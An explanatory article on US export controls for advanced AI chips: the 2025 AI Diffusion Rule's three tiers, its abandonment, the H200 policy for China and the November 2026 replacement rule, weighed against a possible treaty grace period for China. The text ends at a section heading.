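# US AI export-control tiers and the idea of a treaty grace period for China

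## Export controls and grace periods: the background

An export control is a rule that forbids sending listed goods, software or technology abroad without a government license. Since October 2022, the United States has used such rules to keep the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips out of China. In January 2025, it extended them to the whole world through the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and put China in the most restricted one. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the government announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. China remains in the most restricted group under other rules.

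The ozone and climate treaties also sort countries into groups, but they do so to give developing countries lighter duties or more time, and they classify China as a developing country. An agreement on advanced AI could similarly offer China a grace period, a fixed time during which it could delay duties that already bind other countries.

### Why AI depends on a few chips

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of simple calculations, mostly multiplications and additions, over very large amounts of data, and using the finished model takes more of these calculations. The computing power used for both is called compute. Ordinary processors are too slow, so developers use graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, which do many calculations at once, and wire thousands of them together into clusters. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented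 GPU clusters ran mainly on Hopper chips from the American company Nvidia, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

Very few companies can make chips like these. Nvidia designs its chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Each chip also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory and a difficult final assembly step called advanced packaging, and capacity for both is limited. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. China's own output is small. The Institute for Progress estimated it at 1–4% of American AI chip production in 2025 and 1–2% in 2026. But Chinese production is growing, and the same analysis cites a forecast that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC would raise its output for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, about 2.75-fold during 2026.

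This concentration makes control possible. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives three reasons why governments turn to controls on chips before controls on data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. A supplier can withhold a chip much more easily than an idea or a published method. And compute comes in units that a regulator can count. Ansari also points to weaknesses. Export controls by themselves don't let anyone check what a buyer does with a chip after the sale, or notice when a middleman in a third country passes it on. They also don't reveal remote access, the use of chips in another country's data center over a network. The concentration of manufacturing may not last either.

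The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced AI systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). The Institute for Progress estimated that, with no chip exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would obtain 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would.

### Licenses and the reach of US rules

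The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. It keeps a list of controlled items and specifies which destinations require a license for each. To ship an item to one of those destinations, a company applies to BIS, which consults other agencies and then approves or refuses the license. BIS has also written license exceptions, which allow some shipments without an application. In July 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, pleaded guilty to breaking the export rules and paid about $213 million over sales to a Chinese military university, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

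A control that stopped at the American border would do little about chips that come out of a factory in Taiwan. US rules go further. They follow a controlled item anywhere in the world, even where no American takes part in the deal, as the law firm Steptoe explained in May 2025. The general prohibitions in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) cover three kinds of transaction outside the United States:

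- Re-exports. A re-export is a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, in the definition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014). A dealer in Malaysia who bought American chips legally still needs a license to send them on to China.
- Foreign goods with American parts. A server built abroad falls under the rules if it contains more than a minimal share of controlled US content.
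- Foreign goods made with American technology. A product can fall under the rules with no American parts in it at all, if it is the "direct product" of certain US technology or software.

Of these, the foreign direct product rule matters most for AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* restates the version for advanced chips, which covers an item that comes directly from listed US technology or software and is itself an advanced chip or a computer containing one. Whether the rule applies also depends on the item's destination. Since chip designers and factories nearly everywhere rely on some American software or equipment, the rule gives the US government some control over most of the world's advanced chips, including many that never enter the United States.

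### Country groups and licensing policies

BIS publishes in advance how it will treat license applications for a given item and destination. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses a license unless there is a special reason to grant one. Under case-by-case review, it judges each application against stated conditions. It applies a presumption of approval to destinations that concern it less.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS predicted that the change would lead to about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. The change covers only chips that fall below set performance limits and ship from the United States, and exporters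 must meet conditions that include testing by an independent American laboratory. BIS kept the presumption of denial for more powerful chips and for shipments to China from third countries.

Which policy applies depends largely on the destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts countries into lettered and numbered groups, and a country can belong to several. The D groups cover countries of concern: D:1 for national security, D:4 for missile technology, and D:5 for countries under a US arms embargo. BIS draws the D:5 list from the State Department's list of embargoed countries, according to a note in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. China is in D:5, along with Russia and Venezuela. Macau, a Chinese territory, is not in D:5, but the chip rules name it alongside the D:5 countries and treat it much the same way. The D:5 countries and Macau face the strictest US chip controls.

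### Measuring a chip

To say which chips need a license, BIS needed a number. The one it has used since 2023 is total processing performance (TPP), and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as follows:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. This step makes up most of the computation in AI models. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length puts 8-bit and 16-bit speeds on one scale. A chip with several processing units gets the sum of their scores.

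Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip released in 2022, makes a good example. NVIDIA lists its larger version at 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) for 16-bit numbers. That figure carries an asterisk, which NVIDIA's datasheet explains as "with sparsity". Sparsity is a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the speed. BIS counts only the speed without it, so the figure has to be halved, to 989.5. The datasheet already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, which takes care of the 2 in the formula. What remains is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. The 8-bit figure leads to the same place: 3,958 halved is 1,979, and 1,979 × 8 is again 15,832. (Where the results differ, BIS uses the highest.)

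An H100 therefore scores about 15,800, more than three times the 4,800 at which a chip needs a license for China. That score is below 21,000, the processing limit for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026.

Regulators can add up total processing performance (TPP) across chips, which lets them ration compute by total quantity. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* (2025) let each recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s.

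### The controls of 2022 and 2023

Before 2022, Washington mostly restricted named Chinese companies, above all Huawei. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed controls on China as a whole. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to send advanced AI chips, or computers containing them, to China, with a presumption of denial for most applications. It also added foreign direct product rules for advanced chips and supercomputers, and restricted chipmaking equipment. The stated reasons were China's military modernization, including nuclear weapons development, and its surveillance of its own citizens. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its controlled chips that fell just under the limit because their chip-to-chip link was slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second.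 In October 2023, BIS closed this loophole. It introduced the TPP threshold of 4,800, and a lower one of 1,600 for chips with high performance for their area, so that buyers could not get around the limit by ordering more, smaller chips. It also extended the license requirement to dozens of other countries from which chips might leak to China, generally with a presumption of approval. It set a presumption of denial for the D:5 countries and Macau, and for companies headquartered there, wherever the chips were to be delivered.

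### Differentiated obligations and grace periods

Many treaties set different duties for different groups of countries, usually lighter or later ones for developing countries. Lawyers call these differentiated obligations. For example, rich countries might have to cut a pollutant by half while poorer ones only have to report how much they emit. One argument for this is that it is fair for the countries that did most to cause a problem, and grew rich doing it, to act first. Another is that a government with few inspectors and little money may be unable to comply on the first day. Lighter duties also help in bargaining, because no country has to sign a treaty, and one that leaves out a large developing country may not solve the problem. The usual objection is that the exempted countries can become the largest contributors to the problem while the exemption lasts.

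A grace period is a form of differentiation in which all parties accept the same duty but some may start later. Suppose an AI treaty capped the compute used to train any single model and gave developing countries five extra years to comply. During those years, a company in such a country could lawfully train a model above the cap while its competitors elsewhere could not. The grace period would not in itself oblige anyone to sell the country the chips needed to train such a model, although a treaty can contain separate promises of money or technology.

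### Two ways of sorting countries

Export controls and treaties with grace periods both sort countries into groups and treat the groups differently. The United States restricts chip sales according to how much it trusts the buyer's country, while the parties to a treaty give less developed countries more time to comply. Washington counts China among the least trusted buyers, but the environmental treaties have placed it with the countries that get the most leeway.

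US chip controls on China are in force, with or without the three tiers of 2025, while a grace period for China in an AI treaty is only an idea, since no such treaty exists. If governments negotiated one that gave China extra time while the chip controls stayed in place, the treaty would permit China to do things for which the United States still refused to sell it the hardware. This leaves open how much the permission would be worth and whether Washington could credibly offer anything more.

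## How the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, and published it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on January 15. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect at once while the agency collects comments. Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it and until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements.

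In the rule, BIS required a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, then eased that requirement by different amounts for most countries. The text lists destinations without numbering the groups, but law firms and journalists soon called them Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3.

### A license requirement for the whole world

The 2023 controls had required a license for exports to countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, apart from some close partners. The new rule required a license worldwide for chips at or above the main 2023 performance limits and for computers containing them. BIS widened the foreign direct product rule in the same way, so a chip made in Taiwan for a buyer in Brazil now fell under US jurisdiction. The new rule kept the old list of countries for a class of weaker chips.

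The main reason for requiring licenses worldwide was diversion, the resale or transfer of chips to someone the United States would have refused. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited credible public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through foreign subsidiaries in various countries not covered by the controls. As long as exports to some countries needed no license, a buyer could order through one of them. A worldwide requirement would also show the government where large numbers of chips were going, and to whom.

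BIS exempted some ordinary trade with countries outside the most restricted group. To keep supply chains running, it let private manufacturers in these countries receive chips in order to develop, produce or store them, but barred them from using the chips to train AI models. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as those in gaming computers, could go to any of these countries without a license.

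### Tier 1: the trusted destinations

The trusted list has 19 destinations. Twelve are in Europe: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The others are Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States. Because the list includes the United States itself, Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 exempt allies, and Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* describes the group as the United States and 18 close allies.

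The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two criteria for the list. The destination's government had to have measures to prevent the diversion of advanced technology, and the destination had to have an "ecosystem" that would encourage firms to use advanced AI in ways that served the shared security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its partners. BIS did not publish any scores or explain its decisions on particular countries. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members made the list. Those left out included Austria and the NATO members Poland, Portugal and Greece.

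A company in a Tier 1 destination could buy any number of chips without a license if it and its ultimate parent company were both headquartered in Tier 1. It had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone outside Tier 1 without permission, and not to rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. The seller had to send the certificate to BIS only for buyers receiving a total of 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s.

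The promise about renting was meant to limit remote access, but it applied only to training runs above the very high threshold the rule set for its control on AI models. It did not stop a data center in Tier 1 from renting chips to a foreign company for a smaller training run or for running a finished model.

### Tier 2: a quota for each country

Tier 2 had no membership criteria and covered all other countries, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Digital Policy Alert counts about 120 countries in the tier, which seems low because removing the trusted and arms-embargoed countries from the 193 UN members leaves about 150.

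For each of these countries, BIS set an allocation of 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. It would review license applications under a presumption of approval until the country had used up its allocation, and then refuse them. The H100 scores 15,832, so the allocation comes to:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 chips

The figure of 50,000 chips in most accounts of the rule, including Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, is the quota expressed in H100s. The quota limited total performance, so a country that bought chips twice as powerful as the H100 would have reached its limit at about 25,000. It capped the total in place over the three years and did not renew annually. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting.

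Every country got the same quota of 790 million TPP, so India, with more than 1.4 billion people, had the same limit as Iceland, with about 400,000. The quota hardly limited small countries, but companies in a large country would have had to compete for a share. To keep companies from reserving chips they did not need, BIS required a purchase order with each application and generally limited licenses to one year.

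A government could double its country's quota, to about 100,000 H100s, by giving the United States assurances that it would protect the chips. BIS created a list for countries that had done so, but the list was empty when the rule came out. The rule has no procedure for moving a country from Tier 2 to Tier 1.

Small orders, within the yearly limit of about 1,700 H100s per buyer, did not need a license and, according to Tom's Hardware, did not count toward the national limit. To prevent abuse of this exception, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measured the limit at the level of the ultimate parent company, so a firm could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries. It also excluded sales through distributors and required sellers to notify it before any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. But buyers certified how much they had already received from other sellers,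 and BIS would have had to catch any false statements afterward.

### Approved data-center operators

The largest quantities were meant for data-center operators that BIS had checked in advance, which the regulations call validated end users. BIS had opened the validated end user program to data centers in October 2024, and the new rule divided it in two.

A universal validated end user had to have its headquarters in Tier 1. A single approval let it build data centers anywhere outside the most restricted group, but it could place no more than 25% of its total computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any single Tier 2 country. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States. For example, an American cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 of them in Tier 2 countries, with at most 70,000 in any one, so it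 would have needed at least four countries to use its full allowance. It would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States.

A national validated end user could have its headquarters in Tier 1 or Tier 2, but needed a separate approval for each country in which it operated. It received its own limit there, which rose on a fixed schedule:

| Period | Limit per company and country (million TPP) | Approximate number of H100s |
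|---|---:|---:|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 |

Chips sent to either kind of operator did not count against the country's quota, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. A country could host several approved operators, so a Tier 2 country could obtain more computing power than the 50,000-chip figure suggests. With three national operators at the 2027 limit, for instance, it could have had nearly a million H100s on top of its quota.

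The Bureau of Industry and Security set the operators' limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. It published three years of limits at once so that companies could plan.

To get approval for American chips in these quantities, a Tier 2 company had to satisfy many conditions. It had to meet the security standard that the US government uses for its most sensitive unclassified cloud data, and have an outside assessor confirm this every year. Server areas could not have windows, and guards had to patrol around the clock unless the site had an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Twice a year, the company had to report how many chips it had at each site. It could not have ties to the Chinese military, and it had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment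 from Huawei or any other company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau.

Approval of national operators in Tier 2 also depended on diplomacy, though the text is inconsistent about how much. One passage allows the United States to seek assurances from the host government before approving an operator. But the guidelines for operators require an arrangement between the two governments for eligibility, and allow BIS to revoke approval if either side ends it.

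Even an approved operator needed separate permission from BIS to train the most advanced models in a Tier 2 country. It could run and adjust them there, within limits.

### The headquarters test

BIS considered where a company was located and where it and its ultimate parent were headquartered. The German subsidiary of an Indian company therefore could not use the Tier 1 exception, and a Chinese company's data center in Malaysia faced the same presumption of denial as one in Shanghai.

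A company's ownership could matter more than its history or reputation. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an article in a chip-industry newsletter, gave the example of Volvo. Volvo is based in Sweden, a Tier 1 country, but the Chinese carmaker Geely owns a majority of it, so by this reading the rule would have treated Volvo as Chinese and limited its access to GPUs.

BIS had introduced the test for Chinese companies in October 2023, and it stayed in force when the government stopped enforcing the rest of the 2025 rule, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The 2025 rule extended the same approach to companies from Tier 2.

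### Tier 3: China and the other embargoed countries

Tier 3 consisted of the D:5 countries and Macau. Perkins Coie names 22 countries besides Macau, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela, Haiti, Lebanon and Zimbabwe. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it was not changing the strict rules for this group. License applications continued to face a presumption of denial.

China could not use any of the rule's new routes to chips. BIS excluded the D:5 countries and Macau by name from the exception for small orders and from both kinds of data-center approval. A country could double its quota by providing government assurances, but China had no quota. A Tier 2 country could also improve its position by tightening its own export controls, negotiating with Washington or having its operators meet the security standards. These steps would not have helped China under the rule,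 because it was in D:5 due to an arms embargo, which better data-center security would not lift.

Exporters could still send China some less sensitive chips under an older exception. It covered chips not meant for data centers and data-center chips below the main performance limits. The H100 was too powerful to qualify. Exporters had to notify BIS at least 25 days in advance, and BIS and other agencies then checked whether the buyer had military or intelligence ties or planned to combine the chips into a cluster.

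### The control on AI models

The rule also controlled AI models, which BIS had not done before. Training a model means adjusting a large set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines. BIS reasoned that a thief could copy weights and send them anywhere in an instant, so a single leak might be permanent. A thief could also remove safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon.

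BIS therefore required a license to export the weights of any closed model, meaning one whose developer had not published them, if training had taken 10²⁶ operations or more. The rule includes a worked example for counting operations. For each piece of training data, a simple model with N weights needs about 2N operations to produce an output and 4N to work out how to adjust the weights. With D pieces of data, the total is:

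Operations = 6 × N × D

Training a model with one trillion weights on 17 trillion words or word fragments would take about 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold.

A Tier 2 country could still have trained a model at the threshold of 10²⁶ operations by putting its whole quota into one cluster, although BIS expected the leading developers to be well past that threshold by then. At 40% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, 50,000 H100s would complete the run in about two months. With the 1,700 chips allowed under the small-order exception, it would take nearly five years.

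Companies headquartered in Tier 1 could receive controlled weights without a license and store them anywhere outside the most restricted group if the site was secure enough. BIS set a presumption of denial for companies headquartered anywhere else, so on this point a company from India or Poland was in much the same position as one from China.

BIS also wrote a new foreign direct product rule for model weights, which subjected models trained outside the United States on covered chips to US rules.

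The rule exempted published model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security judged that the benefits of open models outweighed the risks for the time being, and it knew of none trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, because nobody would have a reason to steal them. As open models improved, the control would therefore have applied to fewer closed ones. The rule did not restrict using a model over the internet, so a customer in Tier 2 could still send questions to a model whose weights it could not have.

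### Why BIS wanted a global rule

The 2022 and 2023 controls were based on the judgment that even a few advanced chips could help the Chinese military. The 2025 rule also addressed large numbers of chips in countries that were not adversaries. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, more capable models would make it easier to develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. Because training such models took large clusters of chips, the government could influence where they were built and how well they were guarded.

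BIS also saw reasons not to restrict exports too much. Foreign firms might find uses for AI that American ones missed, and American developers might need to build clusters abroad to keep their lead. The quotas and approvals were a compromise between these aims. BIS wanted the technology to spread in stages, to allow time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters and most advanced weights spread around the world.

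The administration also had an industrial aim. The White House fact sheet released with the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), argued that the United States must not "offshore" AI and that the world's AI should run on "American rails". This aim helps explain why the rule required American operators to keep half their computing power in the United States. Preventing smuggling would not have required this, since chips in a Norwegian data center are not much more likely to end up in China than chips in a Texan one.

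### Objections and replies

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. It was concerned that the rule restricted some member states and not others, and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Although goods move freely within the EU's single market, the rule required a company in Germany to get permission before passing its chips to one in Poland.

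Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, called the rule misguided and said it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. SemiAnalysis doubted that Western demand would make up for the lost business, because H100 prices were already falling sharply. In February 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that the quotas would push Tier 2 countries toward Chinese suppliers, because customers could not be sure of getting enough American chips in later years.

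Some critics doubted that BIS could enforce the rule. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the rule as part of an attempt to close every route for chips to reach China. But it warned that tightening the rules did not mean they would be enforced. BIS expected only about 800 additional submissions from companies. That suggests a modest burden on business, but most of the trade would have moved under exceptions and certificates that someone still had to check.

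The rule's defenders could point out that most buyers in Tier 2 would never have needed more than 1,700 H100s a year, and that those that did could apply for a license or for approval as an operator. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supported the rule in April 2025. It wanted BIS to lower the limit for orders without a license, because smugglers could split large purchases into small ones. It also wanted BIS to make it easier for Tier 2 countries with secure data centers to get more chips through agreements between governments.

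The warning about Chinese suppliers was weak in the short term, since China made so few AI chips in 2025, but stronger for later years, when China might have chips to spare and Tier 2 governments would remember how Washington had ranked them. The European objection is harder to answer because BIS failed to explain what Poland lacked that Spain had.

By mid-May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security had received 67 public comments on the rule. It had also told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule and said a replacement would follow, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

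## What has replaced the three tiers and where China stands

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 but did not publish a successor until November 2026. China stayed in the most restricted group throughout those 18 months. During that time, the United States offered China better terms for one class of chip and later restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

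### The announcement of May 2025

BIS announced on May 13, 2025 that it was abandoning the Diffusion Rule. Among other complaints, it said the rule would damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to a quotation published by Kharon, a company that researches trade and sanctions risks. Those countries included Poland, India and Switzerland. BIS did not suggest that the rule had treated China unfairly.

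Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued with the announcement. One warned suppliers that they might need a license if they knew a customer would use the chips to train AI models for Chinese weapons programs or military intelligence. Another advised companies on how to spot diversion. The third concerned chips designed in China. US rules forbid anyone to deal in an item that they know was made or shipped in violation of export rules. BIS warned that this probably covered Huawei's advanced chips, because their makers had used American technology without a license. A data center in Malaysia that installed Huawei chips therefore risked breaking US law.

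Kharon concluded that the administration was focusing more narrowly on China. Tier 2 countries no longer faced quotas, while Chinese companies now faced closer checks when they bought American chips and a new obstacle when they sold their own. At that point China could not buy the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits. The administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

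### A rule in force but not enforced

The announcement did not remove the Diffusion Rule from the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the announcement was itself a rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of GAO before the rule can take effect. Congress can then use a special procedure to reject it.

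The Commerce Department replied that it had only started a process and taken no final action. GAO's May 12 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), accepted this argument for the planned rescission but rejected it for the order to stop enforcement. That order was final, applied to every exporter and in practice removed their duty to get licenses. The department had also said that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact" on the market and third parties, which made it hard to present the order as an internal matter. GAO contrasted the case with a year in which the Education Department did not penalize student borrowers for missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money, whereas exporters no longer had to comply with the Diffusion Rule.

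GAO concluded that the department should have sent the announcement to Congress. GAO could not make BIS enforce the rule, so little changed for exporters. But its decision confirmed that the three tiers were still legally in effect a year after the announcement. A company that shipped chips to Poland without the required license was relying on the government's promise not to enforce the rule. The decision mattered less for China, because the main restrictions on it came from the 2022 and 2023 controls.

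### H200 chips: from presumed denial to case-by-case review

In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is a later Hopper chip with the same processing score as the H100, about 15,800, but with more and faster memory. The offer excluded Nvidia's newer and more powerful Blackwell chips.

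BIS turned the announcement into a rule on January 15, 2026. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory, and it often limits how fast the chip can run a finished model. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS gives as an example, has a TPP of about 20,900, just under the limit.

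A qualifying chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out. The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American order, and that making the chips will not use factory capacity that would otherwise produce equally or more advanced chips for American users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security also capped total shipments of each product to China and Macau at 50% of that product's shipments to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had shipped one million H200s to American customers, for example, it could ship at most 500,000 to China and Macau. Because the cap is set separately for each product, the H200 limit would stop growing once American customers switched from H200s to newer chips, however much computing power they added.

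The Chinese buyer must screen its customers to prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must give BIS a list of remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. The laboratory that tests the chips must have no financial interest in the deal, but it can test a sample from each batch instead of every chip.

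The new policy covers only exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan have to pass through the US on their way to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Washington charged a 25% tariff on eligible chips as they arrived in the US.

Under the January rule, a Chinese cloud company had a better chance of getting a license to install H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore, because BIS kept the presumption of denial for data centers outside China whose owners were headquartered in China. BIS also did not extend case-by-case review to the other D:5 countries, so China had an option that Russia and Iran lacked.

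### What China actually bought

Washington approved H200 sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper products. But on November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping them. She did not say why or whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia also left Chinese data-center revenue out of its forecast for the next quarter.

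The known obstacle was the Chinese government, which had restricted H200 imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, although Chinese companies needed more computing power. Earlier in November, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports. According to the same reporting, summarized by AsiaOne, several major Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 of the chips.

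If the figure of 600,000 is right, the stored chips amount to a great deal of compute:

600,000 × 15,832 ≈ 9.5 billion TPP

That is about 12 times the three-year quota that the Diffusion Rule would have given each Tier 2 country. But the figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives only $4,000 per chip, and an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so most of the stored chips cannot be part of that quarter's sales. Nvidia may have recorded them in other quarters or not yet recorded them, or the estimate may be too high.

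US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so chips that reached the city under a license had already passed US controls, but Beijing was keeping them out of mainland data centers.

China also obtains some chips illegally. The Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang about smuggling on December 3, 2026, according to ABC News.

### A withdrawn draft and the question of subsidiaries

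The Commerce Department drafted a replacement for the Diffusion Rule but withdrew the draft in March 2026. Exporters were left with the older controls, several guidance documents, and the Diffusion Rule itself, which BIS did not enforce. Lawyers were unsure which parts of the rule still applied, particularly those that had repeated or strengthened earlier BIS guidance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

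After BIS stopped enforcing the 2025 rule, it also became less clear whether BIS's 2023 headquarters test still applied to, for example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that it did, for chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese firms might have been able to buy Blackwell chips without a license for about 18 months. It also cited a Bloomberg report that Trump administration officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap.

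Sales to those subsidiaries were lawful if there was a gap. Otherwise, the sellers may have broken the law and could face penalties. The January 2026 rule supports the officials who said there was no gap, because BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, which would have made no sense if those companies did not need a license.

China's commerce ministry objected to the guidance on June 4. Its spokesperson, He Yongqian, accused the United States of abusing export controls "under the pretext of national security" and urged it to end its discriminatory measures, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

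### The rule of November 19, 2026

The replacement appeared in the Federal Register on November 19, 2026, at 91 FR 74970, and took effect the same day. It is another interim final rule, and BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

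The new rule formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. It removed the worldwide license requirement and the control on AI model weights. This also removed the basis for the national quotas. The new rule restored the license requirements that BIS had introduced in 2023 for countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5.

BIS kept two parts of the 2025 rule, as Morrison Foerster explains. One is the exception that lets manufacturers outside the most restricted group receive chips for development and production. The other is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. BIS needed that reach for its new control on remote access, which applies to data centers in any country.

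### Licenses for five more countries

The rule also requires a license to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. All five had been in Tier 2, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives a narrower reason for the requirement, an unacceptable risk that chips sent there would be diverted. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

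The license requirement does not apply to companies headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there, if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore receive chips for a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian or Japanese company building one there needs a license. The Diffusion Rule also favored American operators, but unlike the 2026 rule, it limited how much of their computing power they could place abroad.

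BIS also said it could restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, require licenses for more chip exports, or downgrade those countries' status in the export control system. It could also add companies to the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people to whom exporters need a license to sell controlled goods.

These measures make it harder for China to buy chips through an intermediary. Chinese-headquartered companies in Singapore already needed a license. An independent Singaporean company that secretly bought chips for a Chinese customer might not have needed one before November 2026, but it does now. BIS can therefore examine the buyer before the chips leave instead of trying to trace them afterward.

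### The control on remote access

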